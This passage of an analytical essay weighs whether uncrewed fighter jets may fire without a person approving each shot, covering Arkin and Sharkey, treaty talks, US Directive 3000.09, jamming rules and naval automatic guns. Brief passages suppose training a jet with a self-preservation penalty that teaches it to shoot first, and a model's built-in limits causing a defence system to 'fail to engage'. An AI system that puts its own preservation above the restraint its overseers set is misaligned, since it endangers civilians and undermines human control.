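Sharkey also divides the legal test of proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to limit harm. In his example, software might reduce the number of children killed near a school from 200 to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether the military gain justifies an attack at all, which he thinks only an accountable human commander should do. Arkin's governor handles the easy problem, but for the hard one it uses a table of acceptable harm that people must fill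 in beforehand, without seeing the situation.

Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argues that telling a frightened civilian from a dangerous fighter requires understanding the person's intentions, which a robot could not do. This objection is weaker in air combat, because pilots also have little evidence of intent.

Arkin concedes much of this. He describes his work as "baby-steps", lists target recognition among the unsolved problems and supports a moratorium until such weapons meet international standards. But he argues that a machine only needs to break the law less often than people do in narrow, well-defined situations, which does not require the full moral abilities of a person. In a volume from the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2017), he wrote that battlefield use of this technology was "likely a decade or two away".

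Sharkey answers that human misconduct is no evidence that machines would behave better, and would rather spend the money on training and supervising soldiers. Ramos (2026) also argues for human judgement in *We Shot the Wrong People*, despite the error in his title. He begins with his Ranger platoon's twenty-seven-hour firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Sharkey is right that Arkin needs evidence about machines as well as about people. But Sharkey's own doubt is a prediction about technology, and realistic tests against human crews could prove it wrong.

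### Someone has to order the machine to wait

Even if the software works, a machine that can wait will still fire early if its commanders want it to. Sharkey compares Arkin's robot to a thermostat in a care home. If the law forces the owner to keep the residents warm, the thermostat helps, but nobody would call it ethical, and someone can always turn it down. A commander who is losing could likewise lower the governor's minimum certainty from 95% to 60%, and the aircraft would then attack doubtful targets without any of the reluctance a pilot might feel.

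The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘I’m afraid I can’t do that’* argues that armies want machines that extend their will, so autonomous weapons will be only as ethical as the people who command them. The way military people talk about fearlessness gives some support to this. In 2005 Gordon Johnson, of the US military's Joint Forces Command, praised robots because "They're not afraid" and do not forget their orders. *Warfare* (2026) repeats the phrase in explaining why such weapons appeal to armed forces. Both present fearlessness as a reason that robots will do the job well, and neither passage mentions patience. (Sharkey's response to Johnson was that his washing machine isn't afraid either.)

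The best reply is that software carries out an order to wait more reliably. A frightened pilot may shoot despite the order, while a working governor applies the same threshold on every flight. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), which restates part of Arkin's case, argues that fear and time pressure have always made human decisions opaque, and that AI systems can record the information they processed and the options they rejected. Investigators could then see who lowered a threshold, if the military kept the records and gave them access. The same consistency is also a risk, because one bad setting could affect every aircraft in the fleet.

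This reply works only for restraint that someone thought to order. An essay from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI cites the philosopher Michael Walzer's stories of "naked soldiers", in which soldiers could lawfully kill an enemy but choose not to. Arkin's governor would allow such a shot if an order required it and no rule forbade it. Commanders can write rules stricter than the law, but only for situations they foresee.

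### The price of the aircraft

Arkin writes that robots need not have self-preservation "as a foremost drive, if at all", and that a commanding officer could sacrifice them without reservation. But an officer may be very reluctant to lose a jet that costs roughly $28 million. Ten of the new American jets would cost about $280 million and make up 2% of the planned 500. If they were lost because they held fire too long, the missiles aboard would be lost too, and an enemy might recover the wreckage.

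Engineers might therefore train the jet to protect itself by heavily penalising its loss, and experimenters can measure how that changes its readiness to attack. The penalty might make the jet avoid danger. But if the jet is already within range of a possible enemy, the penalty could teach it to shoot first, which is the behaviour Arkin wanted to remove.

Arkin's supporters can reply that an air force can more easily risk money than a pilot's life to protect civilians. It can decide in peacetime how many jets it is willing to lose to avoid shooting down an airliner, and no pilot has to risk death to carry out that decision. Governments may also react less strongly to losing a drone than to losing a crew. This argument is persuasive while replacements are available. In a long war, however, an air force running short of jets may want each one to defend itself, and could change the software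 accordingly.

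## The case that a person should decide on every shot

Some opponents of autonomous weapons would object even if Arkin's software worked perfectly, because they think a person should make every decision to kill, at the time and about a particular target. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has urged states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines", according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Human Rights Watch and many governments take a similar view. Computer Weekly reports that Egypt's representative told a UN committee in 2023 that algorithms must never be in full control of decisions to kill or harm people.

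Much of the reasoning comes from Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School in New York, and Christof Heyns, a South African law professor who investigated unlawful killings for the UN. The case rests on three claims: people sometimes refuse terrible orders, people can tell when the rules were not written for the situation they face, and letting a machine decide to kill someone offends human dignity. Evidence could in principle refute the first two claims, but the third would stand even if machines made fewer mistakes than people.

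### Refusing an order

A leader who wants to commit an atrocity needs other people to carry it out, and some of them may refuse. In February 2011 two Libyan air force pilots flew their Mirage fighters to Malta and said their commanders had told them to bomb protesters. If the jets had been uncrewed, there would have been no pilots to refuse. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* warns that a dictator could use robots against his own people without worrying that his troops would turn on him.

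The safeguard that refusal provides against an unlawful attack depends on how many people have to cooperate. Suppose an attack needs twenty pilots and each has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If one person with the same chance of refusing directs twenty uncrewed jets, the chance of full obedience is 90%. These numbers are invented, and real pilots influence one another. But a single operator who approves every shot is still only one potential refuser, so keeping a human in the loop does not by itself preserve this safeguard.

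This safeguard also works mainly against orders that are obviously wrong. The Libyan pilots knew that their targets were protesters. A pilot who fires at a radar track 50 kilometres away in a declared war usually has no reason to think the order is unlawful. Historians also disagree about how reluctant fighter pilots are to kill.

### Petrov's false alarm

The standard example of human judgement is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. On the night of 26 September 1983 he was monitoring early-warning satellites from a bunker south of Moscow when the system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov was supposed to pass the warning up the chain of command, but he reported a malfunction instead. He later said he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles and did not fully trust the new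 system. Ground radar had not confirmed the launches either. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected off clouds for the glare of rockets.

A program could have done part of this reasoning. Suppose the chance of a real attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000, and the system always detects a real attack but gives a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. By Bayes' rule, an alarm then has only about a 1% chance of being real. But someone would have had to tell the program to consider these odds, and that a nuclear war would be unlikely to start with only five missiles. Petrov used general knowledge that his instructions did not mention. People who cite him believe that no list of rules can include every fact that might matter.

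Air forces also encounter unusual cases, such as that of the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko, who flew a MiG-25 into Japan at low altitude in 1976 to defect. Software that measured only his speed, height and heading would have had little to distinguish him from an attacker, whereas a person might at least have wondered why he was alone.

Still, Petrov's decision is only an analogy for air combat. He had no weapon to fire, and his superiors would have made their own decision about retaliation, so nobody knows whether a warning from him would have led to war. He had minutes to think, while a pilot who waits too long may be killed in less than a minute. He hesitated because he doubted a sensor, so he is a poor example of reluctance to kill. People also remember him because he was right. If an officer had dismissed a real attack for equally sensible reasons, opponents of requiring a human decision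 would routinely cite that case.

### The dignity argument

Asaro argued for this position in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), and Heyns called for a moratorium on such weapons in a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council. The core argument is that nobody may take a life without considering whether there is good enough reason to. A program compares sensor data with a description of a target. It doesn't understand that someone will die, so if it also selects the target, nobody has considered that person's death. Asaro compares this to a court that lets software convict people, which would wrong the defendants even if a human judge would have reached the same verdicts.

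One objection is that death in war is rarely dignified. Artillery shells and naval mines also kill people whom nobody has considered individually. Most civilians would probably choose a 1% risk of death from machines over a 2% risk from human pilots. Supporters can reply that dignity limits what a state may do to people, whatever those people would agree to. That reply is coherent, but anyone who gives it must admit that they might accept more deaths to have humans make the decisions.

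The dignity argument is especially hard to apply to air combat. Enemy pilots are lawful targets because of their status, and a human who shoots one down does not normally weigh the pilot's life first. If dignity requires such weighing, most ordinary air combat violates it too. A weaker version of the argument requires only that a person choose to attack this aircraft, knowing that someone is probably aboard, and take responsibility for the killing. This version avoids the objection, but it requires less than the word "dignity" suggests, and it does not apply when the target is another uncrewed jet.

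### What people do with the decision

Arkin would reply that people also kill from fear, anger and obedience. Less than four weeks before Petrov's false alarm, a Soviet fighter pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. He later said that he had seen its rows of windows, but he obeyed the order to fire.

The best argument for human approval is that it can add to the software's checks. An air force could require both the software and a person to approve each shot. Suppose that the software wrongly approves shots at 2% of civilian aircraft and the person at 5%. If their mistakes were independent, both would approve a shot at only 0.1%. An operator on the ground would also not have to decide while afraid of being shot down.

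In practice, the operator and the software would make some of the same mistakes, because people tend to trust a computer's recommendation (automation bias). Requiring both to approve a shot would also block more shots at real enemies. A second check does little to prevent unquestioning obedience if the same commander sets the software's thresholds and gives the operator orders. A person therefore adds protection only if they assess the evidence independently and are free to refuse.

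Another objection is that combat pilots already kill from too far away to see anyone. This weakens the claim about reluctance most, because killing a symbol on a screen is easier than killing a person in view. It weakens the claim about unforeseen situations less, because Petrov was also looking at a screen. He needed context, and a pilot or controller can have plenty of that without seeing the target.

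### What meaningful human control would demand

Campaigners call their standard "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 brought into the debate in 2013. It means a person understands and can direct a particular use of force, and does more than press a button. The phrase has no agreed legal definition, and diplomats now prefer "context-appropriate human judgement and control". In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch cares more about how states describe such control than about which term they use.

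In *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024), Article 36 worries mainly about weapons that work from a general target profile, because the user does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike. The group also supports treating a weapon as autonomous if it needs only nominal human input after activation. A pilot who approves every cue within a second would be hard to distinguish from someone giving only nominal input.

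For an uncrewed fighter, the standard would require the operator to have information, time and a real power to refuse. The operator would need to know which sensor produced the track, how old the data is, what the identification is based on and whether any airliners are nearby. They would also need some idea of how the software can fail. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' functional understanding of a system a key component of meaningful human control. If engineers change the software, the operator would need to learn what changed.

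The operator would then need time to ask a question and use the answer, and critics say a fast fight may not allow it. The question can be as short as "Declare", but the controller may need to check a flight plan before replying.

An operator has the power to refuse only if the aircraft cannot fire without their approval and they can refuse without ruining their career. A system that fires when a countdown ends, or that is allowed to fire when the data link breaks, does not meet the first condition. Because a missile may be impossible to recall, the operator must be able to refuse before weapon release. A record of refusals would be useful evidence that operators are judging each shot, since one who has approved 500 recommendations in a row may have judged them all correctly or may have stopped checking.

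However, meaningful human control does not necessarily require a decision on every shot. During the UN talks, the chair asked whether people could exercise control indirectly, before a system selects its target, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. *Rolling text*, a December 2025 draft by the experts who negotiate for governments on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), suggests that they could. It would have states limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks that a weapon can carry out autonomously. Nobody would need a limit on autonomous attacks if a person had to approve each one. Many governments that speak of human control over life and death are therefore negotiating over a text that would not require a person to decide on every shot.

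### Where the treaty talks stand

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a new rule. In 2023 they asked the expert group to draft the elements of an agreement without deciding whether it would be binding.

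The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomed the report's statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but complained that Russia, the United States and others had weakened the text. The final version no longer refers to predictability and explainability, which an operator would need in order to know what an approval will lead to. It also no longer refers to ethical considerations, so the dignity argument has no obvious place in it.

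Support for binding rules is broad. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that favour a binding instrument in general and 76 that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 70 of them members of the convention. On 29 October 2026, 163 states in the UN General Assembly's First Committee voted for a non-binding resolution urging negotiations, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states abstained, including China. The committee handles disarmament and includes every UN member. A year earlier it had voted 156 to 5 for a similar resolution, with eight abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

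The convention's review conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed that it start negotiations, while the United States had suggested a five-year process towards a non-binding document. The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts have two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

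The campaigners' description seems closer to the truth, since the states that resisted a binding treaty this year can do so again in 2028. Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere without them, as governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the United States and Russia probably would not. Inspectors would also struggle to check compliance, because an uncrewed jet that waits for approval can look exactly like one that does not. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that public information doesn't always reveal how far people were involved in a particular attack.

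### Whether the rules would protect a crewed fighter

The proposed rules would probably cover an uncrewed jet that attacks crewed military aircraft on its own, but they would not ban it. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the description in the expert group's final report, which covers any system that can find, choose and lethally attack a target without an operator stepping in. That applies in the air as well as on the ground, and shooting down a crewed fighter often kills someone. Because the test is what a system can do, the jet would presumably count even when it attacked only drones.

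The December draft adds that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human set the parameters of its targets. Under that wording, the US Air Force could not avoid the rules by having its jets fire at whatever fits "pilot-defined parameters". EJIL: Talk! also warns that the final description could cover parts of a wider network. In the Australian test, a crewed fighter identified the target and a radar aircraft authorised the shot. If software had done both jobs, those two aircraft might have counted as parts of an autonomous weapon along with the Ghost Bat.

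Rules can cover an autonomous weapon without prohibiting it. The draft from the GGE on LAWS would let autonomous weapons target only military objects, and a fighter is plainly one. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly. The ban on targeting people most likely would not apply to an uncrewed fighter, because it aims at an aircraft, even if that aircraft has a pilot inside. The ban on unpredictable weapons might apply if reinforcement learning had produced behaviour that nobody could anticipate. Otherwise, the ICRC would restrict the uncrewed fighter but not outlaw it.

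Such a rule would protect a soldier on foot from a machine's decision to kill, but not a pilot in a cockpit. That distinction makes sense if the aim is to protect civilians, who are easier to confuse with soldiers than airliners are with fighters. It is harder to square with the dignity argument, which holds that it is wrong to let a machine decide that a person should die.

Peacetime interceptions are even harder to regulate. According to Human Rights Watch, the final report narrowed the rules from all international law to the law of armed conflict. If two states are not at war, that law arguably begins to apply only when one attacks the other. It could then cover the first missile but might not cover the decisions that led up to it, such as sending an armed, uncrewed jet to fly close to another country's patrol.

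## The case that human judgement can be given in advance

Many people in air forces accept that humans should decide whether to kill but deny that a person must approve every shot. In their view, commanders exercise judgement when they set the area, the time, the types of target and the rules of engagement. The machine then acts within those limits.

### The argument

If judgement means weighing reasons carefully, a planning room is a better place for it than a cockpit. A commander planning a patrol may have hours or days and can consult intelligence officers and lawyers, while a pilot may have 90 seconds and a radar track. Several people can also read the commander's order and object to it before the aircraft takes off, and the order leaves a written record.

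Air forces already rely on human judgement given in advance when they declare an enemy force hostile or fire a missile that homes in by itself. Supporters of advance judgement would lengthen the time between the human decision and the explosion from perhaps a minute to an hour.

An order for an uncrewed jet might contain these limits:

- Patrol a block of airspace 100 kilometres by 60, closed to civil traffic, from 02:00 to 02:40.
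- Attack only two named types of fighter, and only when the radar and the infrared camera agree on the type.
- Hold fire on anything that answers the coded query for friendly aircraft.
- Fire no more than two missiles.

A commander can estimate how much such limits reduce the risk. Suppose n aircraft that are not lawful targets enter the area each hour, the patrol lasts t hours, and the jet misidentifies each of them as a target with probability e. The expected number of wrongful attacks per patrol is then roughly n × t × e. With 30 such aircraft an hour, a 40-minute patrol and an error rate of 1 in 10,000, this is 0.002, or one wrongful attack in 500 patrols. If closing the airspace cuts the traffic to three aircraft an hour, the rate falls to one in 5,000 patrols. The cap on missiles limits the harm if e is much higher than expected.

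These numbers are invented, and the weak point is the error rate, e. A commander controls the length of the patrol and has some control over the traffic, but has to rely on testers for e. If they measured it in clear weather against cooperative targets, the commander may have accepted a much larger risk than the order suggests.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised directive requires designs that let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that a person has selected.

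The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the 2012 version had no human-in-the-loop requirement, and the policy adopted in 2023 did not add one. Because the key phrase mentions commanders as well as operators, a commander can exercise the judgement through an order given beforehand.

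The US policy leaves open how much judgement is "appropriate", as *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, complains. There is a reasonable case for flexibility, since a gun that shoots down incoming missiles needs less supervision than a jet hunting for fighters. But the policy doesn't seem to forbid an official from deciding that two hours' authority to fire across a large block of sky is appropriate.

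The directive's main safeguard is a senior review. Three officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before it enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. A modified weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or targets differ substantially from those the officials approved.

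That last requirement will be awkward for uncrewed fighters if the Air Force starts updating their software overnight. Most updates would be too minor to put before three senior officials. But a small change to a reward function can alter a trained program's behaviour a good deal, so someone will have to test the new version to find out whether the change was substantial.

Some weapons do not need the senior review:

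- Semi-autonomous weapons.
- Weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, under an operator's supervision, against attacks that are urgent or too numerous to handle one by one.
- Weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, also under supervision.
- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which would include some jammers.

Both defensive exemptions cover only "materiel targets", meaning equipment. A missile clearly qualifies. A crewed fighter is a less clear case because there is a person inside, but the Pentagon could arguably apply one of the exemptions to an uncrewed jet that shoots down a crewed fighter threatening another uncrewed jet. The general requirement for human judgement would still apply. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews "in cases of urgent military need", according to Breaking Defense, and a war the United States was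 losing would surely qualify.

It is hard to know how demanding the review is in practice. In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found officials less willing to answer after the revision. The 2019 answer could mean that the review discouraged people from proposing such weapons, or that the exemptions covered everything anyone wanted to build.

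Air Force officers sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. At a 2026 aviation conference, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger said the directive requires humans to remain in control of lethal decisions (Aerospace America, 2026). He added that in practice operators confirm that a target is hostile and authorise weapon release. A test squadron in Florida requires its programs to get permission even for simulated shots. These are good practices, but the Air Force chose them and could move to preset limits without breaking the directive.

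### What changed in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV, quotes a new chapter describing an expected move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". According to the chapter, the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The chapter also includes a warning against relying on AI output without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop "for critical operational decisions". The chapter describes a possible future, so it doesn't strictly conflict with the official's statement, but it shows that military planners are leaning towards greater autonomy.

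President Trump then ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, set a 90-day deadline of 3 September and called for a review every year after that. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The memorandum also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command. This fits well with judgement given in advance, because a jet that attacks only what a general's order allows is respecting that chain even if no one approves the shot.

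Some members of Congress want a firmer rule. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). Such a provision could still allow preset limits if it counts issuing the order as exercising that authority.

If commanders and engineers make the important decisions beforehand, someone has to check their work. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports findings by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress. The Pentagon division responsible for the careful use of AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April. Meanwhile, the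 Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the memo came two months after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed the command. Understaffed oversight is a more serious problem when judgement is given in advance than when a person approves each shot, because nobody makes a later decision at which they could catch a bad setting.

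### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic disputed for much of 2026 who may set such limits. The Pentagon wanted Claude, Anthropic's language model, to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to its use for mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons, and the company wanted humans to make the final decision to use force.

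When negotiations failed, Hegseth had the department designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, which excludes its models from Pentagon systems and defence contract work. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department reasonably feared a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety restrictions. A month earlier, a judge in California had sided with Anthropic in a separate case about broader restrictions.

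The appeals court ruled on procurement law, not on whether autonomous weapons are lawful or wise, and nobody in the case proposed having Claude fly a fighter. But the dispute exposes an ambiguity in the idea of judgement given in advance. A rule that Anthropic trains into a model is also human judgement, fixed before the mission by people who know the software well. The Pentagon objects that those people are outside the chain of command. The presidential memorandum now requires agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that many people read the memorandum's rules on ending contracts as a response to the dispute.

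Democracies have good reason to let elected governments, rather than suppliers, decide how a country fights. But engineers are often the first to know that software is unreliable. If a supplier cannot refuse a use it considers unsafe, the Pentagon needs its own testers to have that power.

### Whether a person is too slow

The usual reason for giving authority to fire in advance is that air combat happens too fast for anyone to approve a shot. Two simple calculations, which assume constant speeds and no manoeuvring, illustrate where this is true.

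Suppose two jets fly straight at each other, each a little below the speed of sound, and the distance between them shrinks by 540 metres every second. They go from 80 kilometres apart to 30 in

50,000 / 540 ≈ 93 seconds.

An operator could ask the controller to declare the group, wait twenty seconds for the answer, study the track for another thirty and still have about forty left. If the jets were supersonic and closing at 900 metres a second, the whole interval would shrink to about 56 seconds, which is tight but still enough for a short question and a decision.

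Now suppose the two jets have met and are making a head-on gun pass, closing at 400 metres a second. They go from 3,000 feet apart to 500 feet, a distance of 762 metres, in

762 / 400 ≈ 1.9 seconds.

Nobody on the ground can assess the situation, decide and send a command in that time, and even a pilot in another jet could do little to intervene. So a person can approve the first long-range missile shot but cannot direct a gun attack that follows it.

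Supporters of advance authority can reply that deliberation carries a risk even when there is time for it. Ten seconds of deliberation brings the jets 5.4 kilometres closer together. An opponent whose aircraft needs no approval can use those seconds to fire first and force the other side to turn away. A commander might accept some risk of error to avoid that. But on a tense peacetime patrol, a ten-second delay is well worth accepting to check whether the other aircraft is an airliner.

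Once a person has decided to attack a particular aircraft, the calculations support letting software manage the rest of the fight with that aircraft, including further shots. But speed alone doesn't justify letting the software choose which aircraft to fight.

### One person and several aircraft

A person supervising several jets has less time for each decision. If four groups approach at once, the 93 seconds allow about 23 seconds for each, even if the operator does nothing else. An operator in another fighter also has to fly that aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen commands the Air Force unit that is working out how to use uncrewed fighters. In the Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), he calls the mental burden of managing other aircraft "quite high", though he expects it to fall as the software improves. The Florida squadron flew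 two crewed fighters with two uncrewed jets in a long-range scenario to study this workload. Aerospace America reports that the team developed recommendations on how to display the software's planned actions in the cockpit, but gives no measurements.

In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested 42 US Navy personnel on a simulation of missiles that could change targets in flight. Each person supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles and redirected them to urgent targets while handling other tasks. With 16 missiles, people did significantly worse on three measures of performance and understood the situation less well. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance drops sharply once an operator is busy more than about 70% of the time.

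That threshold can be used to estimate roughly how many jets one person can supervise. If each jet requests a decision every two minutes and each decision takes 20 seconds (both invented figures), one jet keeps its supervisor busy 17% of the time, four jets 67%, and five 83%. The operators in the experiment didn't have to fly the missiles and weren't under fire, so a fighter pilot would probably reach the limit with fewer jets.

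A supervisor who is too busy may approve requests without really checking them. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight task, some with a computer aid that was usually right. Those with the aid noticed 59% of the problems it failed to report, while those without it noticed 97% of the same problems. Students with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted the aid.

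The participants in that study were students, not trained pilots, and no lives depended on the gauges. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a study closer to air combat, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile, with advice from a person or an AI system. People who knew a little about AI were the most inclined to rely on it too much, and this tendency was weaker among those who knew more. This suggests that training can help, though a survey of the public is weak evidence of how tired crews would behave under fire.

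Advocates of advance judgement can cite these findings. If an overloaded pilot approves whatever the software recommends, the approval adds very little and lets everyone pretend that a person has checked the target. A carefully written order might involve more judgement than forty hurried approvals on a tablet. But commanders can show the same bias when planning software proposes the patrol area and the target list. An air force can also reduce the load by giving each pilot fewer jets, or by having the software refer only doubtful cases to the pilot and reject the plainly bad ones itself. The evidence therefore supports improving the approval process at least as much as abolishing it.

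### What a jet should do when the link breaks

An enemy will try to jam the radio links between uncrewed jets and their supervisors. An air force has to decide before take-off what the jet will do then. It has three basic choices:

| Rule | What the jet does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw | Leaves the area by a planned route | The enemy can clear the sky with a jammer |
| Hold | Stays and keeps watching, but does not fire until the link returns | The jet is a target that cannot shoot back |
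| Continue with prior authority | Carries on attacking within the limits set beforehand | The facts behind the order may have changed |

Withdrawing poses the least risk to airliners and is the least likely to start an accidental war. It suits peacetime patrols, where a missed interception is usually better than a mistaken attack. In a war, however, it would give the enemy a strong reason to buy jammers, because jamming could leave a base that relied on uncrewed jets without its defence within minutes.

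Holding keeps the jet available in case the link returns, and its sensors may record something useful. But an enemy who knows the rule could attack during the jamming and inflict heavy losses. A commander could let a holding jet fire at missiles aimed at it, which would give it some protection without allowing it to search for aircraft to attack.

Continuing is the choice most consistent with advance judgement. Unlike the other rules, it also protects against fake orders. Speakers at the conference warned that an enemy might fake communications as well as block them. A jet that relies on fresh orders might act on a false one, which a jet following orders loaded before take-off could ignore.

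The weakness of an order given in advance is that it can go out of date. A ceasefire may begin, or a damaged friendly fighter may fly home through the area with a broken transponder. Suppose that each minute there is a 0.5% chance of a change that would have led the commander to cancel the order. After ten minutes without contact, the chance that the order is out of date is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 5%. After an hour it is about 26%. Real changes are less regular, but the calculation shows why authority to continue should expire quickly.

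Directive 3000.09 requires a system to complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intended and, if it can't, to stop or get further input from the operator. A jet whose link is jammed could therefore keep attacking within those limits, but it would have to stop before exceeding them because the operator couldn't provide that input.

A combination of rules seems better than any one alone. If the link went down after a person had approved an attack on a particular aircraft, the jet could finish that attack, provided its sensors had not lost track of the target. It would start no new attacks while the link was down, and after a few minutes it would go home. The enemy would still gain something by jamming the link. An air force that found this disadvantage too great could loosen the rules in airspace closed to civil traffic during a declared war, where a supervisor would have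 fewer mistakes to catch.

### Cases the order did not foresee

Supporters of advance judgement argue that an order need not foresee every case if the jet holds fire whenever something doesn't fit the order. Such a jet would not fire on a hot-air balloon in the patrol area, for example, because the balloon is not on the target list. This partly answers critics who argue that no order can cover everything that might happen.

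Unforeseen situations are dangerous when they resemble one the order covers. Russia and Ukraine both fly the Su-27, so one may belong to either side. An enemy pilot who has decided to defect still flies an enemy jet. In both cases, the software would find every condition satisfied and would fire.

Navies have some experience of giving judgement in advance, because many warships carry defences that can fire automatically. The best known is Phalanx, an American radar-guided gun that entered service in 1980. In automatic mode it searches for incoming threats, assesses them by features such as speed and heading, and fires unless the crew stops it. In January 2024 Yemen's Houthi movement fired a missile towards the destroyer USS Gravely, and a Phalanx shot it down about a mile from the ship. The engineers could not have foreseen that particular missile, but a general rule about fast objects heading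 for the ship was good enough.

Leaving an automatic defensive weapon switched off can also be deadly. In 1987 an Iraqi jet hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx anti-missile gun was on standby. A missile moving at 300 metres a second covers its last 1.5 kilometres in five seconds, so a crew that has not given permission to fire beforehand may not have time to give it.

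The record also includes mistakes. In 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS Jarrett, in automatic mode, fired at decoy material released by the battleship USS Missouri, and some rounds hit the Missouri. In 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6 attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members survived. Investigators concluded that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was out of range. The human decision made in advance was wrong, and the gun did not correct it.

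These defences work under conditions that an uncrewed fighter would usually lack. They protect a small area for a few seconds at a time, and nearly everything that flies at a warship very fast and very low is a weapon, normally with nobody aboard. The sailors who switch the gun on are on the ship, where they can see the surroundings and have a strong interest in the gun working properly. A fighter patrol may cover thousands of square kilometres and could meet a crewed aircraft whose pilot has not yet decided what to do.

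The naval example therefore supports letting an uncrewed jet shoot down missiles aimed at itself or at an aircraft it is escorting. It gives much less support to letting the jet attack any fighter of a listed type for forty minutes. To justify that, an air force would need evidence from trials in which some of the aircraft matching the description were ones the jet should not attack.

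## Whether fear keeps fighter pilots from attacking

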